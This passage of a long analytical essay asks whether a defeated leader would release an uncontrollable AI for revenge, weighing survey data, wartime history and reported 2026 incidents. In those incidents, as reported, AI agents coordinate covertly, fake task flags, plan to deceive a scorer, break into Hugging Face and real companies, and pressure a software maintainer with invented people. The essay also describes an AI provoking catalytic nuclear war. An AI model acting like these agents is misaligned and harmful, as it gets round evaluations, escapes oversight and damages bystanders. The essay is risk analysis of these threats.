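By late 2026 the president would almost certainly have heard of an AI getting out of hand, since AI agents had broken into real companies' computers during tests that summer. Such an accident is much harder to dismiss than an engineer's warning. A model by Roussel and colleagues offers some support for this objection. In it, a state that considers the loss of control bad enough will pause its AI programme if its rival does, and beyond a higher threshold it will pause even if the rival keeps racing. A frightening accident could push a state past either threshold.

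Tan is more pessimistic. In his model, a limited disaster does not slow a winner-takes-all race, and can speed it up if each side trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Suppose deploying an AI costs 1, and a country gives its own AI a 50 per cent chance of being safe but its rival's only 45 per cent. If a disaster would mean a loss of 10, the country prefers to deploy first when the prize is worth more than 1, compared with 2 if it gave both AIs a 50 per cent chance. If an accident leads it to expect a loss of 20 from a disaster, it prefers to deploy first for any prize. The president could reason this way only if the invaders were about to run a dangerous AI of their own, perhaps one captured from the data centre.

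The president can also blame an accident on careless foreign companies, or on a fault in their AI that the home-built system lacks. A contained accident may even strengthen the belief that a released AI can be recalled. Rendall and colleagues describe similar complacency about nuclear weapons, where decades without a nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence will never fail.

Even so, repeated accidents would probably shake the confidence of some leaders who were hoping for a rescue, and of some of the engineers they depend on. The accidents would not discourage a leader who wanted revenge, because that leader would see an AI escaping and doing serious damage as evidence that the weapon worked.

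## Why might harm to the rest of the world not deter the leader?

In the earlier example, a leader preferred an AI disaster to defeat only if they gave a stranger's loss less than 3 per cent of the weight they gave a compatriot's. Few people would admit to caring so little about strangers, but a leader could act as if they cared that little for several reasons, some of which do not require unusual cruelty.

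### A world without the nation

A leader may believe that the world is worth nothing without their country. In a 2018 documentary by Vladimir Solovyov, a pro-Kremlin commentator, Russian president Vladimir Putin said that a nuclear war would be a global catastrophe and could mean the end of Russia. He then asked, "Why would we want a world where there's no Russia?"

Putin's question was about a Russia that somebody had already decided to destroy, which is much worse than losing a war. According to Meduza's *Contrary to public opinion, President Putin is not in favor of nuclear annihilation*, he said in the same answer that Russia could use its nuclear weapons only if its early warning system detected missiles heading for Russian territory, and that he hoped the plan would remain theoretical. Without that context, the question sounds like a threat to destroy the world rather than lose. He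 was also describing a deterrent, and a leader who wants to deter an attack has good reason to sound indifferent to everyone else's fate.

In the same documentary, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Talks about Being a Villain, Annexing Crimea and Trusting Women*, Putin was asked about his reputation as a global villain. He said that the interest of Russia and its people was his guiding light, and that if he was serving it, "I don't care about anything else." He was answering a question about his reputation, so the remark is weak evidence of how he would weigh foreign lives.

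Some writers claim that Kim Jong Il, who ruled North Korea until 2011, said he would destroy the earth if his country lost a war, because an earth without North Korea was no use. The remark is unverified. The Los Angeles Times' *Defector Suggests N. Korea Has Atom Arms, Paper Says* describes a better-documented threat. It reports that Hwang Jang Yop, a senior official who defected in 1997, wrote that North Korea could turn the South into a "sea of flames" and scorch Japan. That threat was limited to two countries the regime considered enemies and did not extend to the whole world.

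Losing a war seldom destroys a nation. Germany and Japan were both rich democracies within a generation of 1945. A leader who concludes from a defeat that the world has lost its value must also believe that the nation cannot outlive the regime. Hitler came close to believing this. According to Speer, he said in March 1945 that if the war was lost, the German people would be lost too, and that it was unnecessary to preserve what they would need to survive, because they had proved to be the weaker nation. But he also said that the future belonged to the stronger people of the east, so even after giving up on his own country he had not concluded that nobody else should have a future.

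### Treating bystanders as guilty

Another leader might care about innocent people but think hardly anyone is innocent. This is typical of ideological fanaticism, which some researchers describe as a "fanatical triad" of certainty, hatred and unlimited violence.

Fanatics are certain because they believe that they have found an authority that cannot be wrong, such as a holy book, a party or a leader, and that doubting it is wicked. They divide the world into good and evil, blame the evil side for nearly every problem and think it deserves extreme punishment. Because they believe everything is at stake, they accept any means of winning and may come to see compassion as weakness. All three traits matter, because a Nazi without certainty could still change his mind, one without hatred would have no reason to kill on a large scale, and one who refused to use violence would do little harm.

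Fanatics also tend to find new enemies. Stalin executed fellow communists, and the Islamic State murdered Muslims whom it considered insufficiently pious. A fanatical president could likewise come to see neutral countries as enemies, perhaps because they traded with the invaders, refused to send weapons or did nothing to stop the bombing of the capital. The president would then count their people's suffering as a reason to release the AI.

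By one tally, fanatical ideologies helped cause eight of the ten deadliest mass killings since 1800. Those ten account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths in all mass killings with more than 100,000 victims. The tally depends on debatable choices, such as counting the Second World War as three events, and other causes contributed to every case. The Mongol conquests, centuries earlier, suggest that rulers can kill on a vast scale without much ideology.

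People who are not fanatics can also deny that civilians are innocent. Slovic and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, asked 2,957 American adults about an imaginary war with Iran. In the scenario, Iran had attacked first and the United States would eventually win on the ground, but a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end the war sooner. The survey also asked about eight attitudes, including support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. People who held at least five of them were almost five times as likely to support a strike as people who held one or none. One participant wrote, "There are no civilians in a land that is a proxy terrorist state." About 65 per cent of those who supported a strike thought their choice was virtuous, compared with 70 per cent of those who consistently rejected one.

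Some of the eight attitudes, such as opposition to gun control, are as much about American party politics as about punishment. But Democrats and Republicans who were equally punitive gave similar answers, so party loyalty alone does not explain the result.

People may also harm others first and decide afterward that their victims were guilty. Toshimi Mizobuchi trained recruits for Unit 731, the Japanese army's germ warfare unit, which killed civilians and prisoners of war in experiments. Half a century later he said the victims had been "either spies or conspirators already sentenced to death", according to Cooper's *Tokyo Must Address the Actions of Its Wartime 'Killing Machine'*.

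In all these cases, however, people condemned one group and spared another. Fanatics usually promise a better world to a race, a class or the faithful, and an uncontrollable AI could kill those people too. A fanatical president would have to believe that the AI would spare the favored group, or that the group's members would be glad to die.

### Numbers too large to feel

A leader may accept that the victims are innocent and still feel very little for them. Slovic and Lin (2026) call this psychic numbing in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. People judge risks partly by how they feel, and their concern grows more slowly than the number of victims and can even decline as that number rises.

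The survey about Iran tested this by showing each participant only one of two possible strikes. Of those who read that a strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing the ground war. Support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6 per cent, among those who read that it would kill 2 million, twenty times as many.

The participants then chose again with both strikes available. Among those who had previously seen only the larger strike, support for it fell to 5.1 per cent, so the comparison made them notice the difference. But the share who wanted either strike rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent, because the smaller one now looked merciful. "It's kind of like a bargain," one person wrote. Releasing the AI could similarly become more attractive if an adviser presented it alongside something even worse.

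Participants were much more sensitive to the deaths of their own soldiers. When they were told nothing about American losses, about one in seven supported a strike. When they were told that 40,000 American soldiers would otherwise die, 50 per cent supported the smaller strike and 35.9 per cent supported the larger one. Even when only 100 soldiers were at risk, more than a fifth preferred a nuclear strike. Anyone who accepted 2 million civilian deaths solely to save 100 soldiers would be valuing a civilian's life at less than one twenty-thousandth of a soldier's, far below the 3 per cent in the earlier example.

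That comparison is rough. Some participants also wanted to shorten the war or punish Iran, and the civilians belonged to the enemy, so the answers reflect hostility as well as indifference and do not show how much Americans would care about people in a neutral country. The participants were also not completely indifferent to civilian deaths, since the larger strike was clearly less popular when many soldiers were at risk, and about 70 per cent of all choices favoured continuing the ground war.

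An online survey of ordinary Americans is also weak evidence of how a ruler would react. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) raises the concern that many leaders of new nuclear powers run highly personal regimes, so their psychological biases have more influence on what the state does. That would make numbing more dangerous in a dictator than in a voter, but it does not show that dictators are more prone to it.

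If the president is numb to large death tolls, better information may not help much. Slovic and Lin point out that the participants had exact casualty figures and still did not give them proportionate weight. The chief engineer might therefore be no more persuasive warning of a billion deaths than of a million.

Numbing removes a deterrent without giving the leader a motive to release the AI, and it could also weaken the desire for revenge. A leader who cannot feel the difference between thousands of enemy deaths and millions would get little extra satisfaction from ruining the victors' whole country instead of one of their cities.

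### Distant harm from a machine

The harm from releasing an AI might not begin for weeks or months, and might never happen. Slovic and Lin argue that in a crisis, leaders become preoccupied with immediate goals such as saving troops or stopping an attack. The later effects of a nuclear war, such as ruined harvests and the collapse of healthcare, feel too vague to weigh against those goals. An AI disaster would be even vaguer, because military planners can estimate how many people a bomb will kill, but the president's engineers cannot say which systems the AI would attack or whether somebody would contain it first. A president who wants to release the AI can therefore assume that it would do little damage or be contained.

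The president may also feel less responsible because the AI would choose the victims. A general who bombs a city has to pick the city, whereas the president would only have to connect a computer to a network. The experiments described earlier give this idea only mixed support. People did more damage when they could hide in a group, but the students tested by Staněk and colleagues did no more damage when they could blame chance.

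None of those experiments closely resembles the president's position. The president has repeated the order after a warning from the chief engineer, and would find it hard to deny responsibility to anyone who was in the room. The president seems more likely to avoid thinking about the victims than to sincerely believe that the AI alone was to blame.

A leader who wants revenge may not want to avoid responsibility. People who take revenge often want their victims to know who is hurting them and why. Distance from the harm is more useful to a leader who is gambling on rescue, because that leader needs to avoid thinking about what happens if the gamble fails.

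### Leaders who expect to die

A leader who expects to die within days will not live to suffer from an AI disaster, so their own safety gives them no reason for restraint. They may still care about other people, as dying people do when they write wills and worry about their families. Even after Hitler had decided to kill himself, he apparently gave no order to use nerve agents. Castro was willing to see Cuba annihilated in 1962, but for a cause he expected to outlast the country.

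Fanatics are often willing to die for a cause. Japan's kamikaze pilots crashed their aircraft into American ships in the hope of saving their country. They were willing to die so that something they valued more than themselves could survive, but an uncontrollable AI might destroy that too.

A leader who welcomed an apocalypse would be harder to deter. Shoko Asahara, who led the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, taught that a catastrophic war was coming. In March 1995 his followers released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. But the immediate aim seems to have been to disrupt an expected police raid, and Asahara had promised that his followers would survive the war, so even he was trying to save his own group.

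Religious belief could remove this deterrent. A leader who is certain that the righteous will go to paradise may not see their deaths as a loss, and may see everyone else's deaths as justice. Yet many rulers have believed in paradise and a final judgment without trying to bring about the end of the world. Most religious traditions leave its timing to God, so a ruler who forced it would need a special reason to think the decision was theirs.

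### What pulls the other way

Children give a leader a personal stake in the future. If the president's daughter lives in a neutral country, harm to the wider world includes harm to her, and the president would care about her even if numb to the suffering of strangers. But this restraint can fail in the most committed followers of a collapsing regime. Joseph and Magda Goebbels had their six children poisoned in Hitler's bunker on 1 May 1945. Magda had written to her adult son that the world after Hitler and National Socialism would not be worth living in.

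A wish for lasting fame can also restrain a leader, because it requires that people survive. The day before he killed himself, Hitler signed a political testament that defended his career and predicted a rebirth of the Nazi movement. He would have had no reason to write it if he had expected no one to survive. But the wish for fame could make a leader more destructive if they would rather be remembered as a monster than as a failure.

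A defeated ruler can also cite harm to the rest of the world as an honourable reason to stop. When Emperor Hirohito announced Japan's surrender on 15 August 1945, he told his people that fighting on would destroy the nation and also lead to "the total extinction of human civilization". The threat to Japan was probably far more important to him, but mentioning the threat to civilization let him present surrender as a service to humanity, which a proud leader may find easier than admitting that the enemy has won.

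Religion may impose limits as well as remove them. Iranian officials have said that their country did not answer Iraq's chemical attacks in kind during the 1980s because their leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, objected on religious grounds. Sceptics reply that Iran lacked the weapons for most of the war, and Iran later acknowledged that it had developed a chemical weapons capability towards the end. In the survey about Iran, people who were more certain that hell exists were also more likely to support a nuclear strike. A leader's devoutness therefore matters less than what the leader's religion permits.

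Hope that the nation will recover counters the belief that the world has lost its value. A president who thinks the country could regain its independence in 20 years has a reason to leave the world intact. But this hope can also sustain hatred, because the president may want the country to survive so that it can fight another war.

### The plan to spread plague in California

Japan's leaders faced a choice in 1945 that resembled the president's more closely than most. They were losing the war, and Unit 731 could breed plague-infected fleas, a weapon that might spread far beyond its target. Under a plan called Operation Cherry Blossoms at Night, submarines would carry small aircraft across the Pacific to drop the fleas on Californian cities, starting with San Diego. The planners finished in late March 1945, but General Yoshijiro Umezu, the chief of the Army General Staff, then rejected the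 plan.

He reportedly explained later that germ warfare would turn the war between Japan and America into "an endless battle of humanity against bacteria", and that Japan would "earn the derision of the world". If this was his real reason, he stopped an attack with a weapon that nobody could recall because he cared about the rest of the world, or at least about its opinion.

There is reason to doubt that concern for humanity was Umezu's main reason for rejecting the plan. *I-400 and Operation Cherry Blossoms at Night* (Cox, 2021), a history published by the US Navy, says that he rejected it partly because the navy did not yet have the five large submarines it needed. According to Cox, Umezu took a renewed interest in August, when it seemed that more of them might be ready in time for an attack on 22 September. If he had mainly been concerned about humanity, the availability of more submarines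 would not have changed his mind.

Veterans' accounts also suggest that the plan was not abandoned in March. Mizobuchi told Cooper that he had helped to train pilots for the operation in July 1945, and that only the surrender stopped it. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, adds that Mizobuchi intended to use 20 of the 500 recruits who had arrived that month. Another veteran, Ishio Obata, acknowledged that he had been a chief of the attack force but would not discuss the details. Either Umezu's rejection in March was not final, or the unit kept preparing despite it.

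Umezu's record makes it unlikely that he objected to plague weapons in general. From 1939 to 1944 he commanded the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force in Manchuria to which Unit 731 belonged. In October 1940, the unit helped spread plague in the Chinese city of Ningbo. After the war he was a defendant at the Tokyo war crimes trial, where seeming to have protected humanity would have helped any defendant. According to China Daily (2022), an American prosecutor concluded in December 1946 that there was too little evidence to link any of the defendants to germ warfare.

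The sources do not settle the matter. Cox relied on later books and articles, Cooper was writing an opinion piece, and the veterans were recalling events from about 50 years earlier. According to *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, the Japanese authorities destroyed the research sites and military documents after the surrender, so better evidence may no longer exist.

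Revenge may not have been the main motive for the plan either. Cox describes it as retaliation for the firebombing of Japanese cities, but by another account the navy had proposed it in December 1944, about three months before the firebombing of Tokyo. A former naval captain who had worked on it described it as a gamble rather than a final act of spite, telling a newspaper in 1977 that Japan had been losing badly and that any means of winning would have been acceptable.

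Japan also held back from a different germ attack on the United States. According to Meiji University (2024), the army first considered loading balloons with germs that infect people, and later prepared a cattle virus to damage American food production. But the roughly 9,300 balloons it launched across the Pacific from November 1944 carried ordinary explosives and incendiary bombs instead. This restraint did not necessarily come from concern for bystanders.

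Even on the most favourable reading, the veto came from a general judging somebody else's plan, not from a leader bent on revenge. Shiro Ishii, the head of Unit 731, is a closer match for such a leader, and the danger to humanity does not seem to have restrained him. After Japan surrendered, he planned suicide germ attacks on the American occupation troops. Umezu and another general, Torashiro Kawabe, opposed the idea because they did not want Ishii to die, not for the sake of the rest of the world. They asked him to wait calmly for the next opportunity.

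## Would an uncontrollable AI work as a weapon of revenge?

Even a president who does not mind who else suffers needs a weapon that will hurt the invaders. An AI that nobody can direct is a strange choice, because it might do nothing or do its damage somewhere else. There was little evidence of what capable AI systems do outside their limits until the summer of 2026, when several of them attacked real organisations during tests. The investigations that followed give some idea of what a released AI could do and whom it would hit.

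### Three forms of release

A leader could publish the AI's weights, lift the limits on copies already running, or give the AI hostile aims. The order in the invented country lifts the limits and sends copies abroad, but does not tell the AI what to do.

If the president published the weights, the harm would depend on the criminals, companies and governments that chose to run the AI. They would use it for their own purposes, and few of them would share the president's grudge. Publication would also add only what this AI can do beyond the best models that anyone can already download. Many of those models are capable, and a mid-sized country's AI may be weaker than them or a modified version of one. Releasing it would then change little, unless it had some unusual skill.

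If the president lifts the limits on running copies, the harm depends on what the AI is trying to do. A misaligned system might try to get money or computers, or carry on with its last task by more drastic means, and none of these aims has much to do with the invaders.

Only the third form, giving the AI hostile aims, points it at the victor. An AI that reliably attacked whomever the president named would be under some control, but a leader may be able to choose its target at the start without being able to correct or recall it afterwards, just as nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. Revenge requires only the choice of target. But unlike a missile, whose target is fixed, an AI has to keep interpreting its instructions for weeks or months, with nobody to correct its mistakes.

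### What AI agents did outside their limits in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data, the "flag", as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake.

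OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they had worked out how to produce any flag without doing the task. But they assumed the automatic scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so hundreds of agents looked for ways to deceive it, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built a check of that record.

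The attack shows how much agents can organise without human direction. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. But the agents attacked Hugging Face because of a mistaken belief about an exam, not because they had any quarrel with it. This suggests that a large group of agents could pick a target for reasons their owner would neither share nor foresee.

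Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September. In each, Claude was taking part in a hacking exercise with a fictional target. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
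- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real. When Anthropic replayed the episode, the model usually carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

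Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had aims beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. It blamed recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let the task continue. The Opus 4.7 case is the most relevant to revenge, because that model had an enemy to attack and chose the wrong one. An AI told to ruin the invaders could likewise attack the wrong company, ministry or country.

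The third case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

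Mythos 5 often justified such attacks by reasoning that its victims were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the exercise. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A leader would therefore not need an AI that hated anyone, but a system that attacks bystanders for being in the way of its task will not necessarily attack the people the leader hates.

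### How much harm could these models do?

The attacks did limited damage, and the models probably could not have caused a catastrophe. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They did not think the company's report could confidently rule out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and relied on a document that Anthropic had supplied.

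The reason they gave matters when the owner is hostile. A president can switch off safeguards and undo training, so neither would offer any reassurance, but the limits on what the AI can do would remain. Even so, the rating does not directly apply to the president, because it is for a company that wants to prevent a disaster, watches its models and can stop them, while the president would be helping the AI to escape. The same model would be more dangerous in the invented country than at Anthropic, though probably still far from able to ruin a nation alone.

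METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026, and the model solved some that no earlier public model had. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poorly what to measure and which information to prioritise. METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. A released AI would have to carry out a similarly long, open-ended project while people were hunting it.

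METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) directly examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could run without their developers' permission. According to an online summary, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), the agents could plausibly have started small unauthorized operations but could not have made them very hard to remove.

The newest assessment, METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is slightly less comforting. It drew on much more private information than the October review, and METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

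### The aiming problem

The most likely way for a released AI to disappoint a vengeful president is by achieving very little. It might run out of money, break its own software or spend months on something harmless. ChaosGPT, an agent whose user told it to cause harm in 2023, achieved very little. Modern agents are much more capable, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's computers, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended. METR does not know why so many ended at once. An AI without its own computers would depend on machines that somebody else could switch off.

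A losing state would struggle to host such an AI. Bombing, blackouts or the invading army may already have taken its data centres, and foreign companies may cut off its accounts once they learn what is running on their servers. The number of copies that can work at once depends on how many suitable chips they can use, however widely the weights have spread. The victor probably has more computers, more engineers and better AI systems to search for intruders. Such searches are hard even for well-equipped people. METR's investigators made three visits to OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing to understand a single week of activity, and they still relied on AI tools that often made mistakes. A rich victor could afford many such investigations, unlike a poor neutral country.

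If the AI does cause serious harm, the leader's own side may suffer first, because the AI would start with the computers, money and passwords closest to it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI also described a compromise of its own infrastructure that continued after 13 July, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that took part in the investigation. In the invented country, the president has given the AI access to the treasury's foreign accounts, so it could rob the president's own people first.

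This drawback disappears for a leader overthrown by compatriots, because the leader's targets are then at home. Rebels or generals who took power in the same capital would now control the nearest power stations and bank accounts. The leader would still hurt supporters along with enemies, but would not need the AI to cross a border or tell two nations apart.

The AI might also make a deal with the invaders. If it wants computers and electricity, they have more to offer than the defeated president, and it gains nothing by continuing his or her fight. The invaders could promise to leave some copies running in exchange for help in finding the others. They might not keep the promise, and an AI with lasting hostile aims would not accept it. But the president cannot be sure that the AI has such aims, so releasing it could leave the invaders with a useful new system.

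The victor could also manipulate the AI instead of bargaining with it openly. Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate leading AI systems with cleverly chosen inputs. A victor who had captured one copy could test inputs on it until some worked, then use them on the other copies.

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI has a 20 per cent chance of avoiding containment for long enough to matter, and in that case a 25 per cent chance of seriously harming the victor. The combined chance is 5 per cent. If serious harm counts as a loss of 10 for the victor, as a disaster did in the earlier example, the average loss is 0.5. Ordinary missiles that were certain to inflict a loss of 1 would be twice as effective for revenge, and would not harm the rest of the world.

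The president may not care about the average outcome. Someone who thinks that only the victors' total ruin would be just could prefer a 5 per cent chance of it to the certainty of doing them a minor injury. This resembles the gamble of a leader who has only a slim chance of staying in power, except that the president would be gambling on the victors' ruin.

### How the harm could still reach the victor

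The victor's wealth protects it but also gives it more to lose. A country that runs its hospitals, banks and electricity grid through computers has more for an AI to damage than one that has been bombed for two years. An AI that spread indiscriminately could still do much of its harm in the victor's country, because many of the world's connected computers are there.

Occupation also makes damage to the defeated country a problem for the victor. Once the invaders hold the capital, they have to feed its people and keep the power on, or explain why they cannot. The defeated country's residents would still suffer most of the harm.

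The victor may also take a long time to notice an attack. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August, after its first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Unlike that incident, which nobody had announced, a release on a president's orders would probably leak, and the invaders would be watching for it. But they might still not know which of a million machines the AI had entered.

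The worst harm might come from people rather than from the AI. Ankit Panda, an analyst of nuclear weapons policy, argues that an AI could start a nuclear war without access to a nuclear weapon. Nuclear strategists have long worried about catalytic war, in which a third party deliberately sets two nuclear powers against each other or worsens a crisis between them. They usually imagined the third party as a small nuclear state, an ally or a terrorist group with something to gain. Panda (2026) suggests in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* that it could be an AI.

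He has in mind a "self-sovereign" AI, one that can pay for its own computers and keep itself going without human help. Even if war was not its goal, it might find a crisis between two nuclear powers useful as a distraction if they were about to restrict the computers it depended on. It could break into a sensitive system, fake evidence of a military move or forge messages between governments, and the people who saw this would escalate the crisis themselves. An AI competing with other AIs for resources could also set off a crisis by accident. A government that detected the AI during a crisis might conclude that its enemy was controlling the AI.

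Panda presents these as possibilities and accepts that the plausibility of each is debatable. Many things have to go wrong in sequence. The AI has to support itself for a long time, which the models of early 2026 apparently could not do reliably. It has to fool intelligence agencies, which compare many sources and would have AI tools of their own. Leaders then have to escalate, although nuclear powers have been through false alarms without firing.

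A recent incident shows that at least one of these steps can happen. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, the journalist Sam Biddle (2026) discusses a CNN report from September about an analyst at US Special Operations Command. In the spring of 2026 the analyst used an AI model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. This happened although no AI had escaped and nobody was trying to cause a war, so a deliberate forgery might also lead to military preparations.

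Catalytic war might appeal to a defeated president who wants revenge, because two nuclear powers can do far more damage than the president could. But it works only if the victor or one of its allies has nuclear weapons, and the victor has a nuclear rival with whom a crisis is already possible. The president could not choose when the war started or whom the victor fought. A public release might even make such a war less likely, because governments that knew a hostile AI was loose would have reason to suspect it had sent a strange message, and to call each other before acting on it.

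### How AI compares with other weapons

The table gives rough judgements about the weapons as a defeated leader might find them in late 2026.

| Weapon | Available to a loser? | Certainty of effect | Precision | Delay | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Only in nine states | High if it reaches the target | A city or base, plus fallout | Minutes to hours | Commanders and launch crews |
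| Biological | In a few states at most | Uncertain | Poor if the disease spreads between people, better if not | Days to weeks | Scientists and delivery crews |
| Cyber, with human operators | In many states | Uncertain | Good at best, but damage can spread | Minutes to months | A skilled team |
| Uncontrollable AI | In any state with a capable model | Low | Very poor | Unknown | A few engineers |

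Nuclear weapons do almost everything revenge requires. They are quick and devastating, and the leader decides where they land. A nuclear-armed ruler who wanted only to hurt the victor would have little reason to prefer an AI, unless the launch crews refused to fire.

Contagious germs are the closest match to an uncontrollable AI, because both can spread far beyond their target and return to the country that released them. But the effects of germs are better understood. Doctors know how plague spreads and how to treat it, while nobody has seen a hostile AI spread across the world. Not knowing what an AI would do could deter a leader who wanted a dependable weapon, but it could also encourage one who preferred to imagine an enormous effect.

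Cyber weapons are hard to aim, even when people design them for a single enemy. In June 2017, according to the American and British governments, Russian military hackers released a destructive program called NotPetya against Ukraine. It did great damage there, but it also spread through the networks of multinational companies, cost them billions of dollars and reached firms in Russia. An AI agent is harder to stop or aim than a program like NotPetya, which followed fixed instructions, because the agent can choose new targets as it goes.

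The main advantage of an uncontrollable AI as a weapon of revenge is that it needs few people. It is less available than it first appears, because a state's AI may not be powerful enough. As of 2026, the United States and China lead in AI, but both also have nuclear weapons, which would work better for revenge. Most states without nuclear weapons have weaker AI, and would have to steal a leading model or adapt a public one.

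In some cases, a president could both fire the remaining missiles and release the AI, since doing one wouldn't prevent the other. The AI's low chance of success is therefore less of an obstacle than the comparison between the weapons suggests. Releasing it would still have drawbacks for any leader who hoped for exile or cared about people at home. Under the condition for release worked out earlier, extra punishment for a failed attempt also matters most when the AI is unlikely to achieve anything.

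### The leader who would choose it first

A leader would choose an uncontrollable AI first if they had a capable system and a few willing engineers, but no nuclear weapons and no army that still obeyed. They would also have to accept a small chance of enormous harm that they might never see, and care little about the rest of the world. A vengeful leader with any reliable means of striking the victor would probably use that first, and one who wanted to spare their own people would avoid the AI altogether.

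An uncontrollable AI may work best as a weapon of revenge for a ruler who loses power at home within days, when soldiers have changed sides but loyal staff still control the data centre. Such a ruler cannot order an air raid, and the enemies are close to the systems that the AI would reach first. The rarer leader whose spite is directed at everyone would not need to aim the AI.

These failings matter less to a leader who is gambling on rescue than to one who wants revenge. An AI that confused the invaders for a week might save the capital, even if it never did serious harm. The weapon is better suited to delaying invaders than to punishing anybody, though it is not well suited to either.

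More capable AI would change this calculation. Suppose a later system had a 40 per cent chance of avoiding containment and then a 50 per cent chance of seriously harming the victor. The combined chance would be 20 per cent and the average harm to the victor would be 2, twice that of the missiles in the earlier example. Such a change may come soon. In November 2026 ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year before. If the risk is low mainly because AI systems have limited capabilities, it will stay low only until those capabilities improve.

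Greater capability would not necessarily make an AI easier to aim. If developers learned to keep AI systems on their assigned targets, a vengeful leader would have a precise weapon and no need for an uncontrollable one. If capability grew faster than control, the AI would become more destructive to everyone, which would attract leaders who were spiteful towards everyone and frighten those who hated only the victor. Recklessness may also decline as models improve. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic was trying to make its models safer, and a simulation may not predict what they would do outside it.

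The victor would have stronger AI as well. The released system's usefulness for revenge would depend on how it compared with the systems defending against it, and a mid-sized country's AI could easily be a year behind. Copies that could not get past the victor's defences might still do well in countries with older software and few engineers, most of which would have had no part in the war.

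## What could stop the order?

A president who decides to release the AI still needs people to connect it to the internet, copy its weights and disable its shutdown controls. Any of them might refuse. Near the end of the Second World War, Hitler gave an order that would have ruined his own country, and many of those responsible for carrying it out did not do so.

### The Nero Decree

On 19 March 1945, twelve days after American troops captured a bridge over the Rhine, Hitler ordered the destruction of everything in Germany that the enemy might use, including railways, communications, factories and supply depots. Historians call this order the Nero Decree. In the text, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Hitler's "Scorched Earth" Decree (Nero Decree)*, Hitler presented the destruction as a way to weaken the Allies and wrote as if Germany would later drive them out. He made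 army commanders responsible for destroying the military targets, and the Gauleiters, the Nazi Party's regional bosses, responsible for destroying industry and supplies with the army's help.

By the end of the month Speer had persuaded Hitler to give him sole authority to carry out the decree, according to The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall*. Hitler gave in even though he realised Speer would almost certainly obstruct it. The museum quotes the historian Ian Kershaw, who considers the failure to carry out the decree the first obvious sign that Hitler's authority was fading. Many local commanders ignored the order, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Hitler's "Nero Order"*.

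They could disobey without openly defying anyone. Wrecking a factory or power station takes explosives, transport and time, which were all scarce. With the Allies a few days away, a commander only had to be slow. Many of those involved also expected to live in the same towns after the war and would need the water and electricity.

### How far to believe Speer

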